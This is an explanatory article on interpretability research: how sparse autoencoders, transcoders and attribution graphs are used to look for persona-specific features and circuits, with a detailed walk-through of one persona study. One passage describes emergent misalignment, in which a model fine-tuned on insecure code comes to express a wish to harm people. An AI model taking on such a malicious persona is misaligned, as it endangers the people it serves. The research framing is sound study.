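# Finding persona-specific circuits in language models with sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

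## What a persona, a feature and a circuit are

Finding persona-specific circuits is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. A persona here means a consistent speaker whose traits shape the text that the model writes. A large language model can answer the same question as a polite assistant, as a pirate, or, after some kinds of further training, as a character that nobody requested. A circuit is a set of components inside the model, together with the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a behaviour. Researchers looking for a persona-specific circuit want to know whether one persona depends on components and connections that the others do not use.

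In the autumn of 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) showed that an auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), can split a model's internal activity into components, called features, that people can often name. By 2024 some of these features concerned character. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Templeton and colleagues found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, and injecting one of these into a model's activations brought out the same behaviour in its answers. In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented attribution graphs, which map, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. The first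 applications to personas followed later that year. Wang and colleagues, also according to Marks and colleagues, found features for misaligned personas in fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* described patterns of activity that control character traits. Both concern features or directions, not the connections between them.

### One model, many speakers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast collection of text, mostly written by people. The next token depends on who is writing, but the data seldom record that. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats this as a missing variable, since the speakers in the training dialogues have particular emotions, beliefs and goals that aren't labeled. A model that predicts well therefore has to infer something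 about the speaker from the words so far. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them believes and wants.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives an earlier account of the same idea. It describes the model as producing a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation, rather than settling on one in advance. The distribution narrows as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game of twenty questions with a chatbot. If the player gives up and asks for the answer, then regenerates it, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits every earlier reply. They deliberately take no position on whether the characters are explicitly represented inside the model. "Persona"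 therefore starts out as a description of behaviour, and it is an open empirical question whether any distinct mechanism in the model corresponds to it.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) says that the field uses the word "persona" vaguely, and defines it as the set of hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but the way their behaviour responds to the situation persists. This matters in the search for persona-specific circuits because a feature for formal prose may vary a lot within one persona and be common to many.

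After this first phase, developers train the model further on conversations, using examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human ratings and other methods. This post-training gives a chat model its default persona, the Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gives a reason to think the Assistant differs from the model's other personas. Some post-trained models can recognise when they are generating the text themselves, an ability that models without post-training lack and that seems tied to the Assistant in particular. So when researchers compare a pirate persona with the Assistant, their baseline is itself an unusual persona.

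A researcher can obtain a persona in four ways, and each calls for a different comparison.

The default Assistant is the persona a model uses when the prompt doesn't ask for another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded this persona by asking each model their questions both without a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) and with neutral system prompts such as "Respond as yourself".

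A prompted role comes from an instruction like "You are a pirate". The instruction changes the text the model reads but leaves its weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged. Models take on such roles to different degrees. Lu and colleagues had another language model sort models' answers into full role-play, partial role-play (the model shows some of the role but still identifies as an AI) and no role-play, and they kept the full and partial answers separate.

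A model told to be a pirate answers the user as the pirate, whereas a model asked for a story about a pirate writes the pirate's lines as dialogue in a text with a separate narrator. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate settings and finds enough difference between them inside the model to justify doing so.

A persona brought out by fine-tuning depends on changed weights. The standard example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code in reply to simple coding requests then expresses a wish to harm people in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Marks and colleagues explain this as an inference about the speaker. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable in every context. The natural way to study such a persona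 is to give the same prompt to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the two, a method researchers call model diffing.

In practice these cases overlap. Lu and colleagues found that emotionally charged conversations, or ones in which the user presses a model about its own nature, can move it away from the Assistant persona even when nobody has told it to play a role. The label on a prompt is therefore weak evidence of which persona is answering, so researchers have to check the replies.

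### The residual stream and the trouble with neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, maintains a vector (a list of numbers) at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately. The units inside an MLP are called neurons.

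Watching which single numbers in the residual stream change when the model talks like a pirate is unlikely to isolate the pirate persona. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get exactly the same behaviour, so no single coordinate needs to mean anything. Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to one.

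Neurons are better candidates, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. These combinations overlap, but the features interfere little with each other when only a few are active at once.

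Bricken and colleagues also show that training can favour mixed neurons even without superposition. Their example has four equally likely kinds of text, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for just one kind, the model predicts that kind perfectly but has to spread its probability over three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the model always has two tokens to choose between, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, because its loss is lower. For the same reason, a neuron that is active whenever the pirate speaks may well also be active for unrelated text, such as tax law.

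### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder replaces neurons with a longer list of directions. It takes an activation vector x, often from the residual stream, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the standard form, which in shortened notation reads:

z = σ(xE + b)

x̂ = zD + c

The top line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix E, adds a bias b and applies an activation rule σ, which turns most of the results into zeros. The resulting vector z holds one activation for each feature. The decoder, below it, multiplies z by a matrix D and adds a bias c to give x̂, the reconstruction of x. Each row of D is the direction of one feature. A feature is this direction together with its activation, and some papers call it a "latent". Each column of E also corresponds to one feature, but it serves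 as a detector and may respond to more than the signal of interest, so researchers usually take the decoder row as the feature's direction.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where the left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, ‖z‖₀ counts the features that are active, and λ sets the price of each one. Cunningham and colleagues used an older variant that penalises the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) in place of their number. They also had to fix the length of every direction. Otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by making its directions longer and its activations smaller, with no gain in sparsity.

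Three activation rules are common. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero, so the designer chooses how many features are active. JumpReLU keeps a value if it reaches a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise sets it to zero.

A toy example has two dimensions and three features, with directions (1, 0) for "the sea", (0, 1) for "archaic English" and (0.6, 0.8) for "pirate talk". The encoder uses the same three directions, and all biases are zero. Midway through a pirate's reply, the activation vector is x = (1.3, 1.6). Its dot products with the encoder directions are 1.3 for the sea, 1.6 for archaic English, and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.06 for pirate talk. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.8 for every feature keeps pirate talk at 2.06 and sets the other two to zero. TopK with k = 1 gives the same result.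 ReLU with a bias of −1.8 for every feature also keeps only pirate talk but shrinks it to 0.26, which is far too small to reconstruct x.

The reconstruction is 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.236, 1.648), and its squared error is 0.0064. With λ = 0.01, the loss is 0.0164. Describing x as 1.3 of the sea plus 1.6 of archaic English would be exact, but it uses two features and has a loss of 0.02, so pirate talk has the lower loss. With λ = 0.005, the pair has the lower loss, at 0.01 against 0.0114 for pirate talk. Whether a dictionary has a single feature for a persona or only separate features for its parts can thus depend on training settings such as λ and dictionary size, which is a reason for caution when a search finds no persona feature. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into anything from 512 to 131,072 features and did most of their analysis on a set of 4,096. Jørgensen and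 Hansen also warn that no dictionary is guaranteed to be complete.

Once a model's activity is expressed as features, researchers can measure and change them. Danilov and colleagues measure density, the share of samples in which a feature is active. Density depends on how a study counts activity. In theirs, one active token is enough for a sample to count, so a feature that is active on only 1–3% of tokens has a density of 100% for requested stories.

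Researchers steer with a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. Danilov and colleagues express the multiple in units of the feature's peak activation. Lu and colleagues steer along a different kind of direction and scale the multiple to the average length of the residual-stream vector, so steering strengths in the two papers aren't comparable. Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero or to its average. Jørgensen and Hansen describe a more general edit, clamping, which sets the activation to any chosen value, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error, so that whatever the dictionary missed stays in place. In the toy case, clamping pirate talk to zero leaves (0.064, −0.048), the small remainder that no active feature described.

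### Why most graphs use transcoders

The features of an SAE describe what the residual stream contains at one layer, but they don't show how it got there. MLPs sit between a feature at one layer and a feature at a later layer. Because MLPs are nonlinear, the effect of the earlier feature depends on which neurons are on, and that depends on every other active feature. So the instruction to be a pirate makes no fixed contribution to pirate talk. People have traced circuits between SAE features by using gradients to estimate the effect of a small change, or by removing a feature and seeing what happens. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, looked for the earlier features that activate a feature for text in parentheses.

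A transcoder has nearly the same parts as an SAE, an encoder, a sparse layer and a decoder, but a different target. An SAE takes in x and learns to return x. A transcoder takes in what the MLP receives and learns to return what the MLP puts out. It can therefore stand in for the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

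ŷ(ℓ) = Σ a(k) D(k→ℓ), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

where a(k) holds the feature activations at layer k and D(k→ℓ) is the decoder matrix from layer k to layer ℓ. The features must jointly reproduce the MLP outputs at every layer, again with a penalty for activity.

With the MLPs replaced, the only nonlinearities left between one feature and the next are the attention patterns and the normalisation steps. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both at the values they took on the prompt under study. One feature's influence on another is then its activation times a fixed weight. If a feature for "told to be a pirate" has activation 3.0 and its weight to "pirate talk" is 0.5, the edge between them has a value of 1.5. Suppose another feature contributes 0.4 and an error term, for what the transcoder failed to reproduce, contributes 0.16. The total, 2.06, is exactly the value of "pirate talk" before the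 activation rule applies. An SAE does not provide this exact sum of contributions, which is the main reason most attribution graphs use transcoders.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph of this kind shows what information moved between token positions but not why the model attended to those positions. This omission is a problem for studying personas because the words that set up the role are usually in the system prompt, many tokens before the reply.

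A persona feature from an SAE is not automatically a node in a transcoder graph. Someone who has found a "pirate talk" feature in the residual stream with an SAE still has to look for a counterpart among the transcoder's features, and may find several or none. People still tend to describe the subject in terms of SAEs because SAEs came first, several feature-level persona studies use them, and the units of both SAEs and transcoders are called features.

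### Three claims in one phrase

"We found a pirate circuit" can mean that certain features are active only for the pirate persona (the activity claim), that those features cause the persona's behaviour (the causal claim), or that particular connections between them transmit that effect (the connection claim). These claims need different evidence, and a study can support any one of them while providing little evidence for the others.

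For the activity claim, a researcher puts the same few hundred questions to the model under several personas and measures densities. Suppose the results look like this (all numbers invented, in percent of replies):

| Feature | Assistant | Assistant explaining pirate slang | Pirate | Old sailor | Shakespearean actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sea | 3 | 40 | 92 | 95 | 6 |
| Archaic English | 1 | 15 | 88 | 12 | 97 |
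| Pirate talk | 0 | 8 | 96 | 5 | 3 |
| Speaking in character | 2 | 3 | 99 | 98 | 99 |

If the table had only the "Assistant" and "Pirate" columns, all four features would look persona-specific. The sailor column shows that the sea feature isn't specific to the pirate, and the actor column shows the same for the archaic English feature. Together, the two columns show that "speaking in character" responds to role-play in general. The pirate slang column tests whether a feature follows the topic rather than the speaker. Only "pirate talk" passes all these comparisons, and it might still fail if we added another persona, such as a parrot or a smuggler. Calling a feature persona-specific always means only that it wasn't active for the other personas we tried.

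Even a perfect row in such a table doesn't show that the feature causes the persona's behavior. The "pirate talk" feature might be active because the model has just written "Arr", and have no influence on the next sentence. Danilov and colleagues likewise say that activation statistics can only find correlates, and that steering shows causal effects. So the researcher ablates the feature while the model is answering as the pirate, and checks whether the pirate's manner disappears while the answers stay coherent. The researcher then adds the feature to the Assistant and checks whether the pirate persona appears. Doing the same with a random feature of similar strength should have neither effect. The two tests can give different results, because if three similar features produce the pirate's manner, removing one may change nothing even though adding it works well. A feature can also cause a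 persona's behavior without being specific to that persona. Ablating "speaking in character" would probably remove the pirate, but also the sailor and the actor.

The connection claim is the hardest to verify. For example, a graph for the prompt "You are a pirate. What is the weather like?" might show a path from the feature "told to be a pirate" through "pirate talk" to the output "Arr". When the researcher suppresses the first feature, "pirate talk" weakens and the probability of "Arr" drops from 60% to 5%. This shows that the first feature matters, but its influence could have reached the output by another route. The researcher then suppresses it again while holding "pirate talk" at its original value. If the probability of "Arr" stays near 60%, the influence runs through "pirate talk", as the graph shows. If it still falls to 5%, the graph has the wrong path.

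All of that concerns one prompt. The researcher would have to repeat the analysis on other questions before claiming to have found a pirate circuit, and then on other roles before claiming that the circuit is specific to the pirate. It's quite possible that the model has one general route from "told to be X" to "talks like X", and that the pirate and the actor differ only in the features at its ends. In that case the activity claim and the causal claim could both be true of "pirate talk", even though the model uses the same connections for role-play in general.

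## Selecting features for a persona assigned by prompt

A persona prompt changes the activations of thousands of features, and most of those changes have little to do with character. The word "pirate" in a system prompt may activate features for ships, for film titles, or for any instruction that begins with "You are". Selection narrows these features to a list short enough for a person to inspect. One simple method is to rank features by how much their activations differ between texts that show a trait and texts that don't, as *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) does at a single layer. Danilov and colleagues use a longer procedure in which most stages target a particular kind of false positive, so their study is useful to follow step by step.

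Danilov and colleagues studied Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small 34-layer chat model from Google. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) had released SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in *Gemma Scope 2*. Danilov and colleagues used the SAEs from this suite with about 65,000 JumpReLU features per layer, which were available at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. They dropped layer 29 because only a few layers follow it and steering there had little effect on the text. They used layers 9, 17 and 22 to represent early, middle and late processing.

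### Matching what the user says

If a researcher compares the Assistant answering tax questions with a pirate describing a voyage, every feature for taxes or sailing will look persona-specific. Giving all the personas the same messages avoids this.

Danilov and colleagues began with 100 everyday messages, such as one about a broken luggage handle, and wrote 75 variants of each by combining 25 emotions with three directions. With anger, for instance, the user is angry at the model, angry at themselves, or describing someone else's anger. The default Assistant answered all 7,500 variants. Four personas then answered their own 7,500 each: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; and a dog named Poppy. A system prompt of the form "You are X" assigned each persona. In a third setting, Story, the user asked for a story that mentions one of 200 everyday concepts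 and has a character who expresses one of the 25 emotions. Story added 5,000 samples, bringing the total to 42,500. Each reply was 50 tokens long.

The matching is exact for two of the three directions. When the emotion is aimed at the model, the details differ, because a user would thank the Assistant for advice about luggage but thank Jamy for finding a rare album. Danilov and colleagues rely on their density threshold to remove features that respond to such details. That seems reasonable, since a feature tied only to these messages could be active in at most a third of a persona's samples, and the threshold is 40%. However, matching does not control for differences in the system prompt. For example, the word "dog" appears in all of Poppy's samples but in no other speaker's system prompt.

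Danilov and colleagues chose emotional messages because they assumed that these would make differences between speakers more visible. Layer-17 feature 143, which makes the model comfort the user, is active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and all four personas, and in none of the Story samples. The researchers count it among the Assistant's traits, which the personas keep and story characters lack. But the messages may explain part of this difference, because nearly every message in the Assistant and Roleplay settings has a user expressing or reporting a strong feeling, whereas a request for a story presents no one to comfort. Testing neutral messages would show how much of the difference comes from the speaker.

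The range of characters is also narrow. They are a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog, so a feature that is active only for the teacher might respond to any articulate, kindly adult. Fifty tokens are enough to show how a persona begins a reply, but not whether the persona lasts.

### Where in the text to look

The researcher also has to choose the tokens at which to read feature activations. Reading at ordinary words would mostly find features for those words, so Danilov and colleagues read at two groups of positions instead.

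The boundary group consists of the five tokens between the user's message and the reply: the marker that ends the user's turn, a newline, the marker that opens the next turn, the word "model" and another newline. These tokens are the same in every sample, so differences between settings can't come from the tokens themselves. They are also a likely place for the model to hold information about the coming reply. Danilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which activity at the last token before the reply predicted the emotion the model then expressed.

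The personal group consists of "you" in the user's message and "I" in the model's reply, which refer directly to the speaker. These words can occur several times, so a sample counts if the feature is active on at least one occurrence. Danilov and colleagues exclude features that peak at "you" from comparisons between settings, because a story request doesn't address anyone as "you" in the relevant sense.

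The search results depend a good deal on position. At the last newline before the reply, 18 features remained after the whole procedure at layer 9, compared with 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22. Someone who read only that token at layer 9 would have concluded that the model represents very little about the speaker.

### How often a feature must be active

The density threshold is meant to exclude sporadic features, which are active in a few samples because of some detail in the message. Requiring activity in nearly every sample of a persona would be too strict, because SAEs often split what seems to be one feature into several, each covering part of the cases. Danilov and colleagues assume a split into 2.5 parts, based on measurements of other dictionaries that range from about 1.5 to 3. One part would then be active in 1/2.5 of the samples, which gives the threshold of 40%.

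They raise the threshold to 60% for "you" and "I". A sample that contains one of these words has about two of them on average. If a feature is active on 40% of such tokens, independently each time, the chance that it is active on at least one of two is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, which they round down to 60%. Both thresholds are only sensible guesses, because nobody has measured feature splitting in this dictionary.

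Danilov and colleagues describe the 40% threshold as a share of the dataset's samples. Taken literally, this would remove every feature active for only one persona, because each persona supplies only 7,500 of the 42,500 samples, or about 18%. Yet one of the features they kept is active in every Story sample and no others, and Story samples make up only 12% of the dataset. They must have applied the threshold within smaller groups, presumably each setting or persona, which is the sensible way to repeat the procedure.

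### The entropy filter, worked through

A feature can pass the density threshold by being active for everyone. To remove these, Danilov and colleagues compute how evenly a feature's density is spread over six categories: the Assistant, the four personas and Story. If dᵢ is the density in category i, the share of that category is pᵢ = dᵢ / Σd, and the normalised entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 6

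H is 0 if the feature is active in only one category and 1 if it is equally common in all six. They discard features with H above 0.95.

Feature 133 at layer 9, one of the most important in the study, has a density of 4.3% for the Assistant, 100% for Jamy, 45% for Jane, 97.5% for the robot, 100% for Poppy and 100% for requested stories. Dividing each density by their sum, 446.8%, gives shares pᵢ of roughly 0.010, 0.224, 0.101, 0.218, 0.224 and 0.224. The sum −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is 1.61. Dividing this by ln 6 (1.79) gives H ≈ 0.90, so the feature passes.

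Without the division, the value of 1.61 would be far above the cut-off and the filter would delete the feature. In the appendix where they repeat the study on another model, Danilov and colleagues do call their measure normalised. The figure of 0.90 is only an illustration, because these densities count activity at any token, whereas the filter used densities at the selected positions.

Such a clear-cut feature comes close to failing because even a feature that is always active in five categories and never in the sixth has H = ln 5 / ln 6, which is also about 0.90. If its density in the sixth category rises to 20%, H exceeds 0.95 and the filter removes it, even though the feature is five times as common in each of the other categories. The filter therefore tends to remove features that distinguish the Assistant from all other speakers by degree. A stricter cut-off, such as 0.85, would have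 removed even a feature that is never active in the sixth category.

A feature can have a low enough H to pass the filter without being specific to a persona. Feature 143, which comforts the user, also has H ≈ 0.90, because it is absent only from the Story category. It doesn't distinguish the Assistant from the personas, whereas the earlier feature with the same H separates the Assistant from the characters. H is useful for removing features that are equally common in all six categories, but the researcher has to look at the six densities to learn more than that.

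### Features that follow the wording

The model has processed the whole prompt by the boundary tokens, so a feature active there could be responding to the words "You are", which start every persona prompt. Such a feature would have high density for all four personas and low density for the Assistant, so it would pass the filters described so far. Danilov and colleagues test for this by rewording the prompts without changing the request. They replace "You are" with "You're" or "Respond as", and the story instruction with "Tell a story". They keep a feature only if it stays active in at least 40% of samples under each variation.

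For stories, Danilov and colleagues add a harder test, in which the model continues an opening it wrote earlier, with no instruction to tell a story. Features that pass the test with the new instruction but fail this continuation test respond to the start of storytelling. The researchers keep these features and label them "onset-only". Onset-only features make up about 60% of those found only in Story, so without the continuation test a researcher might have mistaken more than half of the list for features of story characters.

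In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how common this kind of error is, though for reasoning rather than personas. They used the same model and suite of SAEs, with a smaller dictionary of about 16,000 features. They ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between the average activation on reasoning text and on ordinary text, divided by the pooled standard deviation, and took the top 100. Then, for each feature, they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate it into ordinary text. At layers 17 and 22, between 78 and 90 of the 100 supposed reasoning features became more active. Across all the models and layers they tested, the range was 45 to 90.

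In a further test of 248 of the remaining features, another language model guessed what each one responded to, wrote text that matched the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning text to avoid the guessed pattern. None of the 248 passed. The criteria are strict, so a feature could fail and still be related to reasoning. But a large difference in a feature's activation between two sets of text is weak evidence of why it is active.

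Ma and colleagues also suggest why sparse dictionaries might favour wording. In their simplified model, a behaviour adds two parts to an activation vector: a fixed cue, like the word "wait", and a part that varies over many dimensions because people can express the behaviour in many ways. Suppose both parts have size 1 and the varying part is spread over 100 dimensions, so that its typical coordinate is 0.1. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4, the best sparse code shrinks every coordinate by 0.2 and sets those smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8. Only about one in 22 of the varying coordinates survives, and the varying part keeps about 1% of its original squared size. The sparsity penalty causes all of this loss, since the example assumes a perfect dictionary.

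A persona would fit this description fairly well. A pirate's "Arr" is the same every time, but his contempt for authority can show in many ways. Ma and colleagues prove the result in an idealised model, for the L1 penalty and TopK, whereas the Gemma dictionaries use JumpReLU. The result still gives some reason to expect that catchphrases will get their own features more easily than attitudes.

The tests by Danilov and colleagues deal with part of the problem. Features at the boundary tokens can't be responding to the persona's catchphrases, because the reply hasn't started. Rephrasing the prompt then rules out features that respond only to the exact words "You are", but not those that respond to the name of the role, which stays in every variation. At layer 9, they report a feature labelled "dog" with 98% of its mean activation under Poppy. One would expect this whether the feature represented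 Poppy's character or dogs. Asking the default Assistant about dogs would help tell these apart, as a control like the pirate-slang column in the invented table earlier.

Features at "you" and "I" didn't go through the rephrasing test, because those words occur at variable positions. This matters most at "I". Jamy and the robot often open with a stage direction in brackets, like wiping a shelf or whirring, so a feature that is active at their "I" may be responding to this format rather than to the persona. It would help to run a version of the insertion test that adds stage directions to the Assistant's replies, removes them from the janitor's, and checks whether the feature's activation follows the stage directions or the persona.

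### Steering as a filter, and a judge to read the results

The last stage tests what the remaining features do, since the earlier stages only measure when they are active. Danilov and colleagues steer with each feature in both directions, at twice its peak activation and at all token positions. They use 12 new prompts: four ask the Assistant about itself, four assign roles outside the dataset (one is Lyra, an elven archivist) and four ask for stories. For each prompt and direction they generate three replies, one by always choosing the most probable token and two by random sampling. They compare the resulting 72 steered replies per feature with 36 unsteered ones.

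A language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, judges the replies, because there are 72 for each of many hundreds of features, too many for people to read. It looks for one coherent effect across six groups of 12 replies (three kinds of prompt times two directions) and lists the replies that show it. The researchers keep a feature if, in at least two groups, at least 10 of the 12 replies show the effect. They then read the judge's report on each remaining feature and label it by hand.

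After all these stages, less than 1% of the features active at the chosen positions remain at each layer: 108 of 11,755 at layer 9, 225 of 31,357 at layer 17 and 196 of 26,364 at layer 22.

To check the judge, Danilov and colleagues drew 25 features at random and had a person label 191 of the steered replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Against these labels, the judge had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.98, so it missed almost no effects, but about one in ten of the effects it reported was false. A second person agreed with the first on 93% of the replies (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.85).

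This is good evidence that the judge can recognise an effect once someone has described it, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are accurate, because the person labelling the replies could see the judge's note on the expected effect. The judge's instructions also state that a feature does one coherent thing. Danilov and colleagues added this because earlier versions of the prompt led the judge to invent a separate effect for each group, and they let the judge label a feature "indistinct" when no common effect appears. The wording still biases the judge towards labels that describe a single coherent effect. A consistent effect also may not be specific to the feature, since random directions can pass the same test.

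### What the surviving features do

Danilov and colleagues sort the remaining features into classes by their effect, and four of these classes matter for personas. A feature belongs to a class if it consistently shows that class's effect in at least four of the six groups.

| Class | Effect of steering | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | More vivid, literary text | 27 | 35 | 30 |
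| Tone | A change of register, such as formal, childlike or gritty | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept | A recurring subject, such as animals or heavy machinery | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | Traits or self-descriptions of the Assistant | 8 | 5 | 2 |

These make up at most 42 of the 108 features at layer 9 and a little over half at layer 22. Most of the others affect punctuation and paragraphing or have no clear common effect.

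The personas differ from each other in their Tone and Concept features. There are hardly any of these at layer 9, but by layer 17 Jamy has "gritty" and "hard work", Jane has "friendly" and "teacher", and Poppy has "childlike" and "young child". At least 94% of the Tone features also have a consistent effect when researchers steer with them in the Assistant setting. Steering with one childlike feature makes the Assistant introduce itself as "a really big helper" and makes the elven archivist describe her library in a small child's words. The feature is therefore specific to Poppy only in that the other prompts seldom activate it.

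The Assistant-inducing features are few, but they are the most informative about how a prompted persona relates to the default one. Danilov and colleagues divide them into three subclasses.

Steering with any of four features, all at layer 9, makes the model respond as the Assistant instead of the character. It stops speaking as the elf and comments on how one might play an elf. With three of the four, this happens even after the character has already replied once, provided the steering covers part of a later user message. Yet these features are not mainly active when the Assistant is speaking. One is active only in Story, in every sample, so someone judging by density alone would have taken it for a storytelling feature.

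Another six features, four of them at layer 17, give a character the Assistant's habits without removing the character's identity. For example, the elf remains an elf but keeps asking whether the user has any questions. On average, these features are active in 82% of Assistant samples and 57% of Roleplay samples.

The last five features change what the speaker claims to be. An early one, feature 2575, introduces the idea of being an AI or a language model. It is active in 95% of Assistant samples, and its rate among the personas ranges from 47% for Poppy to 99% for the robot. By layer 22, only a narrow version of this idea is left, that of being Gemma, a model made by Google.

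Danilov and colleagues conclude that the personas keep a core of Assistant features and add their own features on top, while story characters lack this core. The robot's high figure needs careful interpretation, because a feature for being artificial could activate for any robot. Jane's 77% and Poppy's 47% are harder to explain that way, and comparisons of whole feature sets also support the conclusion. If it is right, a search that keeps only features absent from the Assistant will miss part of what produces the persona.

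They found no feature that produces the Assistant's manner of speaking without changing anything else. The inactivity of certain other features seems to mark that manner.

### Immersive Simulation Mode

Subtracting some Narrative features makes the prose plainer, as expected, but also brings back the Assistant. Six of these features are at layer 9, three at layer 17 and two at layer 22, and steering with them moves the model's internal state along a direction modelled on the Assistant Axis. Features 4360 and 133, both at layer 9, separate the settings so well that Danilov and colleagues treat them as parts of a single state, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode. In this state the model generates text as the character, rather than as the Assistant describing or imitating one.

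They repeated the study on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs that other researchers had trained, and found a similar feature at layer 15. The table gives the densities of all three as percentages of samples.

| Feature | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Requested story | Continued story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4360 | 7.7 | 100 | 98.3 | 90.8 | 96.7 | 100 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 133 | 4.3 | 100 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
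| Llama 101460 | 0.0 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 85.8 |

The two Gemma features differ in the last column. Feature 4360 is mostly inactive when the model continues an unrequested story, and when it does activate, it does so on very few tokens, so it seems to respond to the request. Feature 133 is active through long stretches of the character's speech, on 21% to 43% of tokens. Subtracting it from the elven archivist's reply replaces a scene with silver spectacles and old parchment with a brief hello and an introduction.

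None of these features is specific to a persona. They are active for the janitor, the robot, the dog and people in stories, which makes them real examples of the "speaking in character" row in the invented pirate table. Feature 133 might represent only literary or theatrical prose, which characters usually produce. That would be consistent with Jane's 45%, because her style is the closest to the Assistant's and her replies have few of the theatrical touches that the other personas share. Danilov and colleagues don't claim that these features are necessary or sufficient for the state they describe.

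The emotional messages did help show when the default Assistant slips into this state. Feature 133 was active in 23% of replies to messages expressing stress and 16% of replies to those expressing anger, compared with 4.3% of all replies. It was also active in about 6% of replies to playful messages. One user calls the model a "wise digital oracle" and asks it to settle a quarrel over a shared drive, and the Assistant starts its reply by pretending to adjust its digital spectacles. When the researchers subtract feature 133, the Assistant just offers to help.

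Llama's feature was never active for the Assistant in single replies. To see whether a longer conversation would change this, Danilov and colleagues ran a small pilot in which Qwen-3.7 Max played the user for ten turns, with 12 emotional openings and 12 neutral ones. When the opening was emotional, Gemma's feature 133 was active from the first message and stayed at about 72% of its average level for the personas, while Llama's feature began at zero and reached the personas' level by the fourth turn. Activation remained negligible in both models when the opening was neutral.

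Gemma's result partly reflects how the researchers chose the openings, which had already activated feature 133. Llama's gradual rise is more interesting because nobody chose the prompts for their effect on Llama. But the model playing the user had instructions to keep up the emotional story and, if anything, to "deepen the immersion", so it is hard to say whether Llama drifted by itself or because of the user's messages. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama repeated safety refusals while the feature was active, so an active feature doesn't guarantee theatrical behaviour.

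In the rest of the Llama study, nine Assistant-inducing features of the habit and identity kinds were active in 74% of Assistant samples and 56% of Roleplay samples on average, and in at most 0.1% of stories. These results show that the broader findings carry over to another model and dictionary. Because the dataset, the four personas and the thresholds were the same, the study doesn't show whether the findings also hold for other characters or calmer conversations.

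### How much depends on one dictionary

A label like "feature 133" identifies a feature only within one trained dictionary, and another training run on the same model would produce a different dictionary. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs repeatedly on ten models, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as shared if another run had one pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). In most cases, only about half to two thirds of features were shared.

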